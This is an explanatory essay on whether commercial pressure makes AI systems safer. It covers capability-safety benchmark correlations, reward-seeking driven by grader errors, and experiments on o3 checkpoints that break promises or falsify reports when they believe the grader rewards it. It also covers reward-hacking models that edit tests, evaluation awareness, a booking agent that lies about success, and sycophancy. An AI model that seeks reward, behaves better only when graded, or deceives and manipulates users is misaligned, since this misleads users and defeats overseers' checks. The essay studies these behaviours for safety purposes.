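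Small changes in a measure can produce very different correlations. The Brier score, which measures the error in probability forecasts, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, although people often use it to measure calibration. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time but assigns 100% confidence to every answer, and another is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60% confidence. The second is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24, much worse than the first model's 0.05. A company could train a more accurate model, report a better Brier score and call this progress on safety without improving the model's calibration.

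Ren and colleagues call this kind of misrepresentation safetywashing. But a high correlation supports the market argument if the test measures a failure that matters, because that failure should shrink without special effort. Ren and colleagues accept this, and advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist as models improve.

### What later comparisons found

Studies of newer models have found a less consistent relationship between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models would use harmful tools in simulated tasks, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models released in 2024 and 2025. Models that scored higher on two knowledge tests tended to be better at completing retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding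 blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44).

When the researchers expanded the comparison from 21 models to 40, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, and the correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34. Both changes could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues had already seen an apparent trade-off between two safety tests among seven models disappear among 18, which shows how misleading a small sample can be. Their figures therefore give little reason to think that capability makes models either much safer or much more dangerous overall.

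Individual models differed widely. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of decisions, while OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. Models with similar capability scores also had different safety scores depending on which company made them. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) found a similar spread, with Mistral Large scoring 0.17 for safety and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 scoring 0.89.

Comparing models from the same company removes some of these differences. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 for capability but 0.09 lower for avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash on both measures, by 0.61 points for capability and 0.11 for avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol was the most capable of the 15 models by a wide margin, but it avoided harm barely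 better than Kimi K2.6, which scored 1.06 points lower for capability.

The evidence on honesty looks more encouraging. *DeepSight* (2026) compared open models with more than 30 billion parameters with smaller ones on three tests of honesty and trustworthiness. The larger models scored higher on all three, with average safety rates of 0.47 against 0.40, 0.80 against 0.67, and 0.66 against 0.56. However, a safety rate of 0.47 still leaves plenty of room for dishonesty.

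Sycophancy, one of the measures that got worse with capability in 2024, may also be improving. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored it in Google's Gemini models. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than Flash (1.94 against 1.71). In generation 3, both models scored lower, and Pro was slightly less sycophantic than Flash (1.46 against 1.53). A change in Google's training methods might explain the reversal, though the paper could not confirm one.

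Other evidence suggests that safety depends on training methods. *aiXamine* (2026) found that models built on the same base differed dramatically in safety depending on their later training. Complex safety behaviour did seem to require some minimum size, so capability may make good training possible without ensuring that a developer does it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews the wider literature and finds that some safety properties improve with scale, others worsen and many show a flat or mixed trend, often depending on the method.

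### Models that guess

A current example is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* includes AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that lets a model decline a question. The guess rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

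In late October 2026, the firm's article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported this rate as 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon guessed least, although Carbon scored nine points higher on the firm's index of general capability. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked second.

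The most accurate model isn't necessarily the most reliable. In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%. The test's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and Fable 5.1 scored 46, which implies that it answered about 22% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, which, together with its guess rate, implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 suits a customer who wants as many correct answers as possible, but one who acts on every answer without checking may be better off with Carbon.

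Both measures have improved. In an earlier 2026 snapshot from Artificial Analysis, the highest accuracy was 57% and the lowest guess rate was 17%. Different companies' models held the two records then as well. Carbon ranked first for general capability in October and had a low guess rate, so a developer doesn't have to choose between the two. The gap between companies suggests that guessing depends heavily on what each one rewards in training.

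### Causal understanding or something else?

There is good evidence that models repeat fewer misconceptions as they become more capable, and some evidence that larger models are more honest. There is much weaker evidence that more capable models are less willing to blackmail, less likely to cooperate with harmful requests, or less likely to guess. All three tendencies vary widely among capable models.

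None of the comparisons between models measured causal reasoning separately from general capability. If causal understanding were responsible for the improvement, we would expect models that reason better about causes to fail less often than equally capable models that reason worse about them. Wang and colleagues checked whether one safety test predicts another after adjusting for knowledge, and researchers could use a similar method here with a good test of causal reasoning. Until they do, general knowledge is a simpler explanation for much of the improvement. For example, a model can avoid repeating the claim that people use only 10% of their brains just by having read that it is false.

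The experiments with coins and reward models give the causal explanation firmer support, but the researchers supplied most of the causal understanding. They knew that the coin mattered, not its position, and changed the training data to show it. A smarter agent trained only on the original levels would still have earned full reward by running right. To get this benefit, companies have to pay for people or AI systems to look for spurious correlations before customers encounter them.

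## Why better causal understanding does not supply the right goal

A causal model predicts the results of each action, but it doesn't determine which results an agent tries to bring about. This is the main objection to the premise that better causal understanding reduces alignment failures. In CoinRun, for example, even an agent that understood the game perfectly could not have learned from that understanding which of two equally rewarding goals its developers intended.

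### The same knowledge serves any goal

Richens and Everitt's third theorem shows that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility function. A more accurate model lets an agent pursue its goal more effectively, whether that goal is to serve customers or rob them.

Take the shop's agent that has access to stored card details and cares only about takings. Suppose a charge for an ice cream nobody ordered earns $5 if the customer doesn't notice and costs $45 in refunds and penalties if they do. The charge is profitable on average only if the chance of being noticed is below 10%. One customer in five hardly ever reads a statement and would notice 1% of the time, while the others would notice 30%.

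An agent that knows only the average, about 24%, expects to lose about $7 on each false charge, so it makes none. An agent with the same bad goal that can tell the two groups apart expects to earn $4.50 from each careless customer, so it charges them falsely.

An agent that wanted to treat customers well could use the same knowledge to send careless customers a receipt they would read. So the overall effect of better causal understanding depends on how often training produces a wrong goal, and on whether training that teaches an agent about causes makes wrong goals more common. There is some reason to think it does.

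### What causes reward in every environment

A developer can break many misleading links, like the one between the coin and the end of the level, by varying the training. But in every environment the reward comes from a grader, which is whatever scores the model's behaviour, such as a test suite, a human rater or a reward model. Varying the training can't separate the reward from the grader's score, because the score determines the reward. A good causal learner should therefore work out that the grader's score is what causes the reward.

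An AI can understand how its grader works without making high scores its goal, just as a student can know exactly how an exam is marked and still care about the subject. A reward-seeking AI acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when that conflicts with what users or developers want.

Mistakes by the grader push a model toward giving whatever answer the grader will accept. Suppose a grader rejects the right answer and accepts a wrong one in 2% of tasks. An agent that always does what its developers intend scores 98%, while one that always gives the answer the grader will accept scores 100%. The tasks that separate the two goals therefore reward the wrong one, whereas the levels that separated them in CoinRun rewarded the right one. If the grader never makes a mistake, the two agents tie, and the scores alone can't determine which of them training produces.

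### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes training as a kind of selection. A pattern of thinking becomes more common to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern reinforced, and patterns that were likely at the start have an advantage. Biologists use the Price equation to describe selection. In its simplest form, the change in the share of attempts that show some trait is

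change in share = Cov(trait, reward) ÷ average reward,

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two things rise and fall together. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of attempts and succeeds in 70% of those, compared with 50% of the rest. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018 and the average reward is 0.52. One round of selection in proportion to reward therefore raises the share from 10% to about 13.5%.

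Training can make a trait more or less common even if the grader doesn't check for it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a small simulated policy whose reward depended only on the hidden quality of its actions. Traits that happened to go with high quality became more common, and traits that went with low quality became rarer.

*Physics of RL*, a forum post from March 2026, uses a toy model to ask when reward-seeking should spread in this way. (RL is reinforcement learning.) It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about how to get reward and those that don't. In each training environment, the average reward is

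R = p × s + (1 − p) × l,

where p is the probability that an attempt is reward-seeking, s is the average reward when it is, and l is the average reward when it isn't. The post calls l the local skill, because it consists of habits that work in one environment and may not help in another, such as always running right. Both kinds of attempt can eventually earn full reward, and each improves in proportion to how often the model uses it.

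In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over a skill specific to that environment if it earns more reward at the start and the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also win out from an equal start if it improves much faster. Otherwise the model learns the local skill, and once that skill earns full reward, thinking about the grader brings no further advantage and stops becoming more common.

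Adding environments favours reward-seeking if the tendency to think about the grader carries over from one environment to the next, while local habits have to be learnt afresh in each. As a rough calculation, suppose the frequency of reward-seeking, p, starts at 0.1%, and training reinforces reward-seeking in proportion to both its frequency and its advantage. While p is small, 1/p then falls at a steady rate. If each environment lowers 1/p by 10 before local habits catch up, 50 environments lower it from 1,000 to 500, so reward-seeking is still rare at 0.2%. With about 100 environments, reward-seeking rises sharply. If p had started at 0.01%, this would have taken about 1,000 environments.

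*Physics of RL* defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. Plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic scales, it forms a nearly straight line, so each tenfold cut in the starting probability multiplies the number of environments needed by a roughly constant factor, which is ten in the rough calculation. The pattern also appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed from one another. Those simulations assumed that reward-seeking earned more on average than local skills and carried over at least as well.

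The post warns against taking its details seriously because several of its assumptions are unrealistic. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help a model when it does think about reward. One reader pointed out that arithmetic carries over between environments without being reward-seeking. The same is true of a sincere wish to do what the user asked. A variety of environments should favour general strategies over local habits, but reward-seeking beats the other general strategies only if something else favours it, such as a grader that makes mistakes.

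Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research and published on 3 December 2026, presents a more formal theory. It introduces a way to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, which the researchers tested on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The theory predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

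When the budget is fixed, a developer who adds environments must give each one less practice. Suppose a model gets 100,000 practice attempts and needs 5,000 in each environment to learn that environment's local habit. With 10 environments, each gets 10,000 attempts, so the model has learnt every local habit halfway through training, and a general strategy has no advantage after that. With 100 environments, each gets only 1,000 attempts, so the model learns none of the local habits and the general strategy keeps its advantage until the end.

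If the theory is right, the varied training needed to sell one model to many kinds of customer makes reward-seeking more likely. This is a problem for the market argument, because selling such a model seemed the most promising way for ordinary demand to lead to causal models.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

A reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader and observing whether its behaviour changes (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

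Stating the grader's preference in the model's instructions sometimes exposes reward-seeking. One version of OpenAI's o3, asked for a random odd number, came across a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. But other models recognised the set-up as a test, and one sided with users because it expected graders to reward that. Højmark and colleagues therefore used thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers to train the models to believe certain things about what each party wants. The documents never show an AI acting on this information, so a model can't simply copy the behaviour.

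They also had to rule out an innocent explanation. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and then adopts it, it may have concluded that users like it too. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a particular style, inferred that the leadership must agree, and adopted it. The researchers solved this by setting the grader against another party. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants a feature f and, say, that users want its opposite. Another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

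gap = rate of f (grader wants f, users want the opposite) − rate of f (users want f, grader wants the opposite).

The gap is 100 points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows users, and zero for one that ignores both. When averaging over many tests, the researchers replace each rate r with its log-odds, ln(r ÷ (1 − r)), because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can move only slightly further in that direction.

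They applied this to four checkpoints (saved snapshots) from an o3 training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. The features were matters of taste in programming, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation. With three features, six pairs of parties and two directions, each checkpoint needed 36 retrained copies.

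Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party opposed it. The gap between two parties changed comparatively little when neither was the grader, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents. The gap in the grader's favour clearly rose on short programming problems, but results were mixed on longer, more realistic ones.

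The most worrying results concern honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but couldn't complete its task without it. One of two copies of the model had learnt that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learnt the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
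|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. Before reading any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader wanted the task finished. It apparently put the task first without encouragement, but became very honest once it believed honesty would be rewarded. The gap also grew from small to large in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

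To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose aims they knew. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right party every time. On three other tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average, perhaps because the original model already did and the new training had not fully changed that.

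The researchers then tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, that is, to earn reward by exploiting flaws in the grader. The models had learnt to pass programming tasks by editing the tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for its reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had already judged that reward hacking was weaker in this model. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learnt something broader than how to edit them.

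All of this suggests that the method measures something real, but the evidence for a rising trend comes from a single training run of one model family, OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. The checkpoints had none of the safety training a finished product gets. The tasks were mostly short, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in ways nobody checked. The method also took many attempts to get working, so a small gap in a new model could mean only that the documents hadn't changed its beliefs. A more capable model might also notice that somebody had altered its beliefs.

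The experiment also didn't measure causal understanding. Later checkpoints had received more reinforcement learning, which could have improved their understanding of what produces reward, made them more inclined to pursue it, or both. The distinction may matter little for the market argument, because companies use this training to build the capabilities that customers pay for.

### Behaving differently when graded

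A model that can predict the effects of its actions can also predict what would happen if someone were testing it. Suppose a model gains 1 unit from a shortcut if nobody checks and loses 9 units if a grader is watching. On average, the model gains by taking the shortcut whenever it estimates the chance of being graded at below 10%. If tests are easy to recognise, it will behave well in all of them and may behave badly in ordinary use.

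To take the shortcut only outside tests, an AI system needs a causal model that includes the grader. A system with the same goal that didn't know about graders would take the shortcut in tests too, and its developers would see the problem. Better causal understanding can therefore make a safety score less informative even if the system's goal stays the same.

Anthropic looked for this kind of awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Developers therefore can't rely on reading a model's reasoning to find out when it has a grader in mind. The result doesn't show that Opus 4.8 was reward-seeking, since a model can think about a grader and then ignore it.

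A model's awareness of its graders may also make bad behaviour harder to train away. If a developer penalises a reward-seeking model for breaking a promise, the model may learn only that this grader checks promises. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training against deception carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

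### Better graders and honest habits

The obvious remedy is a grader that makes fewer mistakes, and companies have commercial reasons to build one. If a test suite accepts broken code, a model trained on it will write broken code, and customers will complain. Each grading error the developer fixes also reduces the reward a model can get by predicting what the grader will accept instead of doing the task.

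But customers complain only about failures they notice, and even a perfect grader might not be enough. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues point out that a model could behave badly where grading is absent or no longer influences it. A model that has only ever aimed at approval has no clear aim when nobody is there to approve or disapprove.

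*Physics of RL* is less sure that a reward-seeker would misbehave when nobody is grading it. The model might act on what a good grader would reward if one existed, and so behave well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model might come to pursue something similar to reward instead, and that some of these alternatives are at least as plausible and carry different risks. There is little evidence so far about which of these motives training produces, and a developer would need to know that to predict how a model behaves when ungraded.

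Developers may be able to forecast some bad habits before they spread. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an equation that does this using only measurements made before reinforcement learning begins, which are how common a behaviour is and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. A related equation predicted how much each part of the reward would rise, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 training runs. The developers used such forecasts to change the rewards and filter the data, which suppressed habits such as unnecessary formatting. Reward-seeking is harder to detect than unnecessary formatting because it can look just like good behaviour, so developers would need a reliable way to measure it before they could forecast it.

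Another approach is to reward honest behaviour directly. OpenAI built a set of realistic conversations in areas such as health, law and education to put traits like honesty and openness to correction under pressure. A model given a small amount of training on these conversations outperformed one trained without them, using the same computing power, on over 80% of more than 50 separate tests. Encouragingly, the improvement extended well beyond the conversations used in training.

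But those tests have graders too. The late o3 checkpoint broke only 9% of its promises when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it would have done well on an honesty test if it held that belief. To find out whether training for honesty changes a model's goals, researchers could train two copies of OpenAI's improved model to hold opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards honesty. If both copies kept their promises, that would be much stronger evidence of a change than another high score.

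Honest training may also work better if it comes early. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies a model tries first strongly influence what it learns. The rough calculation about environments also suggests that if early training makes reward-seeking ten times rarer before reinforcement learning starts, developers can use about ten times as many environments before reward-seeking takes off. This would lengthen the alignment window, but not indefinitely, because developers keep adding environments.

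### A causal model without a goal

If the danger comes from combining good causal knowledge with a wrong goal, a developer could try to build a system that has the knowledge but no goal. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in 2025. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero that year to develop it.

A Scientist AI would have a world model that produces theories to explain what people have observed, and a second part that answers questions by working out what those theories imply and how likely each is to be true. It would try to explain people's statements, which might be true, mistaken or dishonest, rather than imitate them. It would also report its uncertainty and would not act in the world.

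One proposed use is as a guardrail that checks what an AI agent is about to do. Suppose an agent wants to delete a set of old files. The guardrail gives 90% probability to the theory that nobody needs them, in which case deletion has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. It gives 10% to the theory that another program depends on them, in which case the chance is 40%. The overall chance of serious harm is

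0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.049,

or about 5%. If the owner has set a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion, even though the likelier theory puts the risk no higher than the limit.

This design removes one important source of reward-seeking. Developers would train the system to explain data, so it would gain nothing by telling a rater what the rater wants to hear. They would still have to train it to report its conclusions honestly. Predictions can also influence events. If a respected system forecasts a bank run, the forecast may cause one, so a system that learnt to make its own forecasts come true would be influencing events as well as predicting them.

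The larger difficulty is that somebody else can add the goal. A customer could ask a Scientist AI which action is most likely to raise profits, have a simple program carry out the answer, and repeat the question every minute. The whole system would then be an agent with a goal that a person had chosen and could read. That is an improvement on a goal that training instilled by accident, but it gives no protection against a customer who chooses a harmful goal or states a good one carelessly.

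### Who would buy a system that only explains and predicts?

Businesses already pay for predictions and then decide for themselves how to act. In medicine or law, where a named person must answer for each decision, a system that gives calibrated probabilities and explains them could be worth more than one that simply acts.

A system that only advises compares less favorably with an agent when the work is routine. Suppose a company spends $4 of staff time on each refund request. An adviser that explains each case and recommends a decision cuts this to $1, because an employee still has to read the explanation and approve the refund. An agent that handles requests by itself needs no staff time, but it makes a serious mistake in one request out of 1,000, and each mistake costs $1,000. If the employee catches all such mistakes and the two systems sell for the same price, each costs the company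 $1 per request beyond its price.

Suppose a new version of the agent makes the same mistake once in 5,000 requests. Its cost falls to 20 cents, and the company drops the adviser. Ordinary mistakes are now rarer, but if the agent has also become more likely to do whatever its grader rates highly, that change may not show up in the company's figures until something goes badly wrong. The gap between the agent and the adviser also widens as agents get faster, because an employee can approve only a limited number of recommendations in an hour.

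Selling the system as a guardrail looks more promising, because the customer gets to keep the agent. Suppose a guardrail costs 5 cents per request, catches 90% of the serious mistakes, and wrongly stops 2% of requests, which then go to staff at $4 each. With the older agent, the cost per request falls from $1.00 to

$0.10 + $0.05 + $0.08 = $0.23.

With the newer agent, it falls only from 20 cents to 15. A company would still buy the guardrail, but it would save much less, and a few more false alarms would wipe out the saving. Demand for the guardrail therefore depends on how often agents make costly mistakes that customers can see, and it would shrink as those mistakes became rarer, regardless of how common other mistakes were.

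Sellers may also combine predictors with agents, as JustAI does for marketing departments. Neither JustAI nor LawZero, which began with philanthropic funding, shows that many customers would pay for a predictor without an agent.

A guardrail would also have to stay independent of the agent it checks. An agent that triggers fewer alarms is easier to sell, so its developer has a reason to train it on the guardrail's outputs. The guardrail would then become another training signal, and the agent could learn to avoid triggering alarms without becoming safer.

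## When the product earns money by influencing its users

The market argument's fourth premise is that no stronger commercial force pushes the other way while it matters. The money a company can make by changing what its users want or believe might be such a force. Buyers reward what they can see and like, so a company can earn more by improving its product or by making people easier to please, and a good causal model of the user helps it do both.

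### Posts, opinions and clicks

Suppose an AI agent chooses the posts in a news app that earns money whenever a user clicks on one. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) use a similar example in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* to ask when an agent has a reason to manipulate people. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that such a system "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable".

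The analysis uses a causal influence diagram, a causal diagram that marks which variable is the agent's decision and which is its utility. Here the decision is which posts to show, and the utility is the number of clicks. The user's opinions are an ordinary variable between the two. One path runs directly from posts to clicks, because some posts are more interesting than others. Another runs from posts to opinions to clicks, because what people click depends partly on what earlier posts have led them to think.

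Suppose the agent picks ten posts for a user, either all calm or all angry. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on each calm post. They have only a 40% chance of clicking on the first angry post, but seeing it makes them angrier, which raises the chance to 70% for each later one. Ten calm posts earn 5 clicks on average, and ten angry ones earn 0.4 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.7.

An agent whose causal model of the user leaves out the effect of posts on opinions compares 50% with 40% and shows calm posts. If the model included that effect, the agent would show angry posts in pursuit of the same goal.

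Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define the second agent's motive precisely. Write O(d) for the opinions the user would have had if the agent had shown posts d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over opinions if, for every optimal way of choosing posts, there is some d for which

E[clicks, with opinions set to O(d)] ≠ E[clicks],

where everything except the opinions still follows from the posts the agent really showed, and both averages take into account what the agent observed beforehand. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe this as splitting the decision into two copies, one of which affects the world only through opinions. In the app, the best choice is ten angry posts, which earn 6.7 clicks. If we switch only the copy that works through opinions to calm posts, the user sees ten angry posts while keeping a calm person's opinions, and clicks on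 4. The two figures differ, so the agent has an incentive to control the user's opinions.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible exactly when the diagram has a directed path from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. The diagram can't show how strong the incentive is, and whoever draws it must already know where the arrows go.

### What it costs to remove the incentive

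A company can't stop posts from affecting opinions, but it can change what it rewards the agent for. Carey, Langlois and colleagues suggest rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. This breaks the path, because current opinions no longer affect the agent's utility. In the example, angry posts now score 4 and calm posts score 5, so the agent shows calm posts. The company gets 5 real clicks instead of 6.7, a loss of about 25%.

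The loss depends on how much of the revenue came from influencing users. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a toy example where the loss is severe. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. The agent gets a reward of 10 if it pushes the person into the river and 1 if it takes the long way round. An agent trained to ignore any benefit from moving the person takes the long way and gets 1.

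The other test, a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, is more encouraging for a company. The same approach slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, and it added less than 15% to the training time. If most clicks come from showing people what they already like, a company can give up manipulation at little cost.

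A recommender can still influence users without an incentive to do so. Users in the simulation became more interested in whatever they saw, so their preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Likewise, if the news app's user had clicked on 55% of angry posts from the start, the redesigned agent would have shown ten of them and made the user angrier as a side effect.

The redesign also depends on a counterfactual, which is what this user would click on if earlier posts had not changed their opinions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't answer such questions beyond a single step without further assumptions. But in their simulation, a crude version that treated preferences as fixed did nearly as well as a more principled one. Lack of motive is therefore probably a bigger obstacle than lack of knowledge. The company in the example would have to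 give up a quarter of its clicks, and the users who benefit may never know that it did.

### Finding the users who can be manipulated

An agent can learn that changing people increases its reward without being given a causal diagram. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on approval from simulated users. The model already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly every test. The researchers repeatedly collected its conversations, noted which ones users especially liked or disliked, and trained it on those ratings.

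In one task, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea.

In another task, users described temptations such as drug use or violence. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of these users likely to reward encouragement, and had the rest reward sensible advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while advising everyone else properly. If it had not been able to tell users apart, sensible advice would have earned the most approval, so the harm came from its better understanding of the user.

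Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Reading ordinary conversations might not reveal the problem either. If 2% of conversations go wrong, an auditor who reads 30 at random has a 55% chance of seeing none of them (0.98³⁰).

The obvious remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. When another model filtered out harmful training conversations, the booking agent stopped lying about its success but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

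Williams and colleagues used simulated users and designed some of them to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would respond this way. It does show that a model can learn to exploit such users even when there are few of them.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked at competition more directly. Two open models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people with different life stories chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what each simulated person thought of both versions.

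They then compared each trained model with its original on 1,024 new items per task, while GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims and other bad behaviour. The table gives results for the second method. A model that does as well as its original wins 50% of comparisons, and "extra wins" are percentage points above that.

| Task | Model | Extra wins | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
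|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The false claims increased even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. For example, one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no such detail. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts also became more common. The one exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate.

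El and Zou's headline figures are relative increases, such as a 188.6% rise in disinformation for Qwen's social media posts, and they sound more alarming than the rates in the table. Llama produced only about three more misleading sales pitches per thousand. Even if each of those turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would explain only 0.3 of the 5.9 percentage points gained. Nearly all of the gain must have come from something else, so a seller who filtered out the false claims would lose very few sales. By the same calculation, disinformation could account for up to 3.1 of the 7.5 points gained by Qwen's social media posts.

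Models trained to predict the audience's thoughts won more often, on average, than models trained only to copy the winning versions. Their bad behaviour also rose more in six of ten comparisons and less in three, with one tie. This is a rough test, and it gives only weak evidence that understanding people better makes models behave worse.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's, in 520 of 925 cases (56%). El and Zou only partly reproduced the rise in bad behaviour when they repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, income and similar facts. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased again, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

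The simulated customers also never received the product, so they could not return a watch case that turned out not to be silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims.

### A chatbot that users preferred

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and users did not penalise this behaviour at first. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

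Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process. It trusted the users' reaction and launched the new version.

The A/B test seems to have worked as a causal experiment, since it correctly found that the update raised approval. But the ratings were the wrong thing to measure, so a more sophisticated causal analysis of them would have supported the same mistake.

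Asking users for more careful ratings might not have helped much. In experiments from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality than those of a less agreeable model. They also had more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and integrity.

OpenAI said in its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But long-term satisfaction also depends on how the chatbot has changed the user's opinions, so the causal path that creates the incentive to influence users remains. Someone who has come to rely on a chatbot for reassurance, for example, may remain satisfied for years.

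OpenAI later made ChatGPT safer, which seems to have made it less appealing to users. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprinted New York Times investigation, raises the question of whether the safer version would undermine the company's growth. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes the investigation, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025. He told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This is fairly direct evidence of commercial pressure against a safety improvement, though it doesn't establish that OpenAI made the chatbot less safe in response.

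Some users protested when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, partly because they found its successor cold (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, so it gave up little by refusing to keep it.

### When the seller gives the instructions

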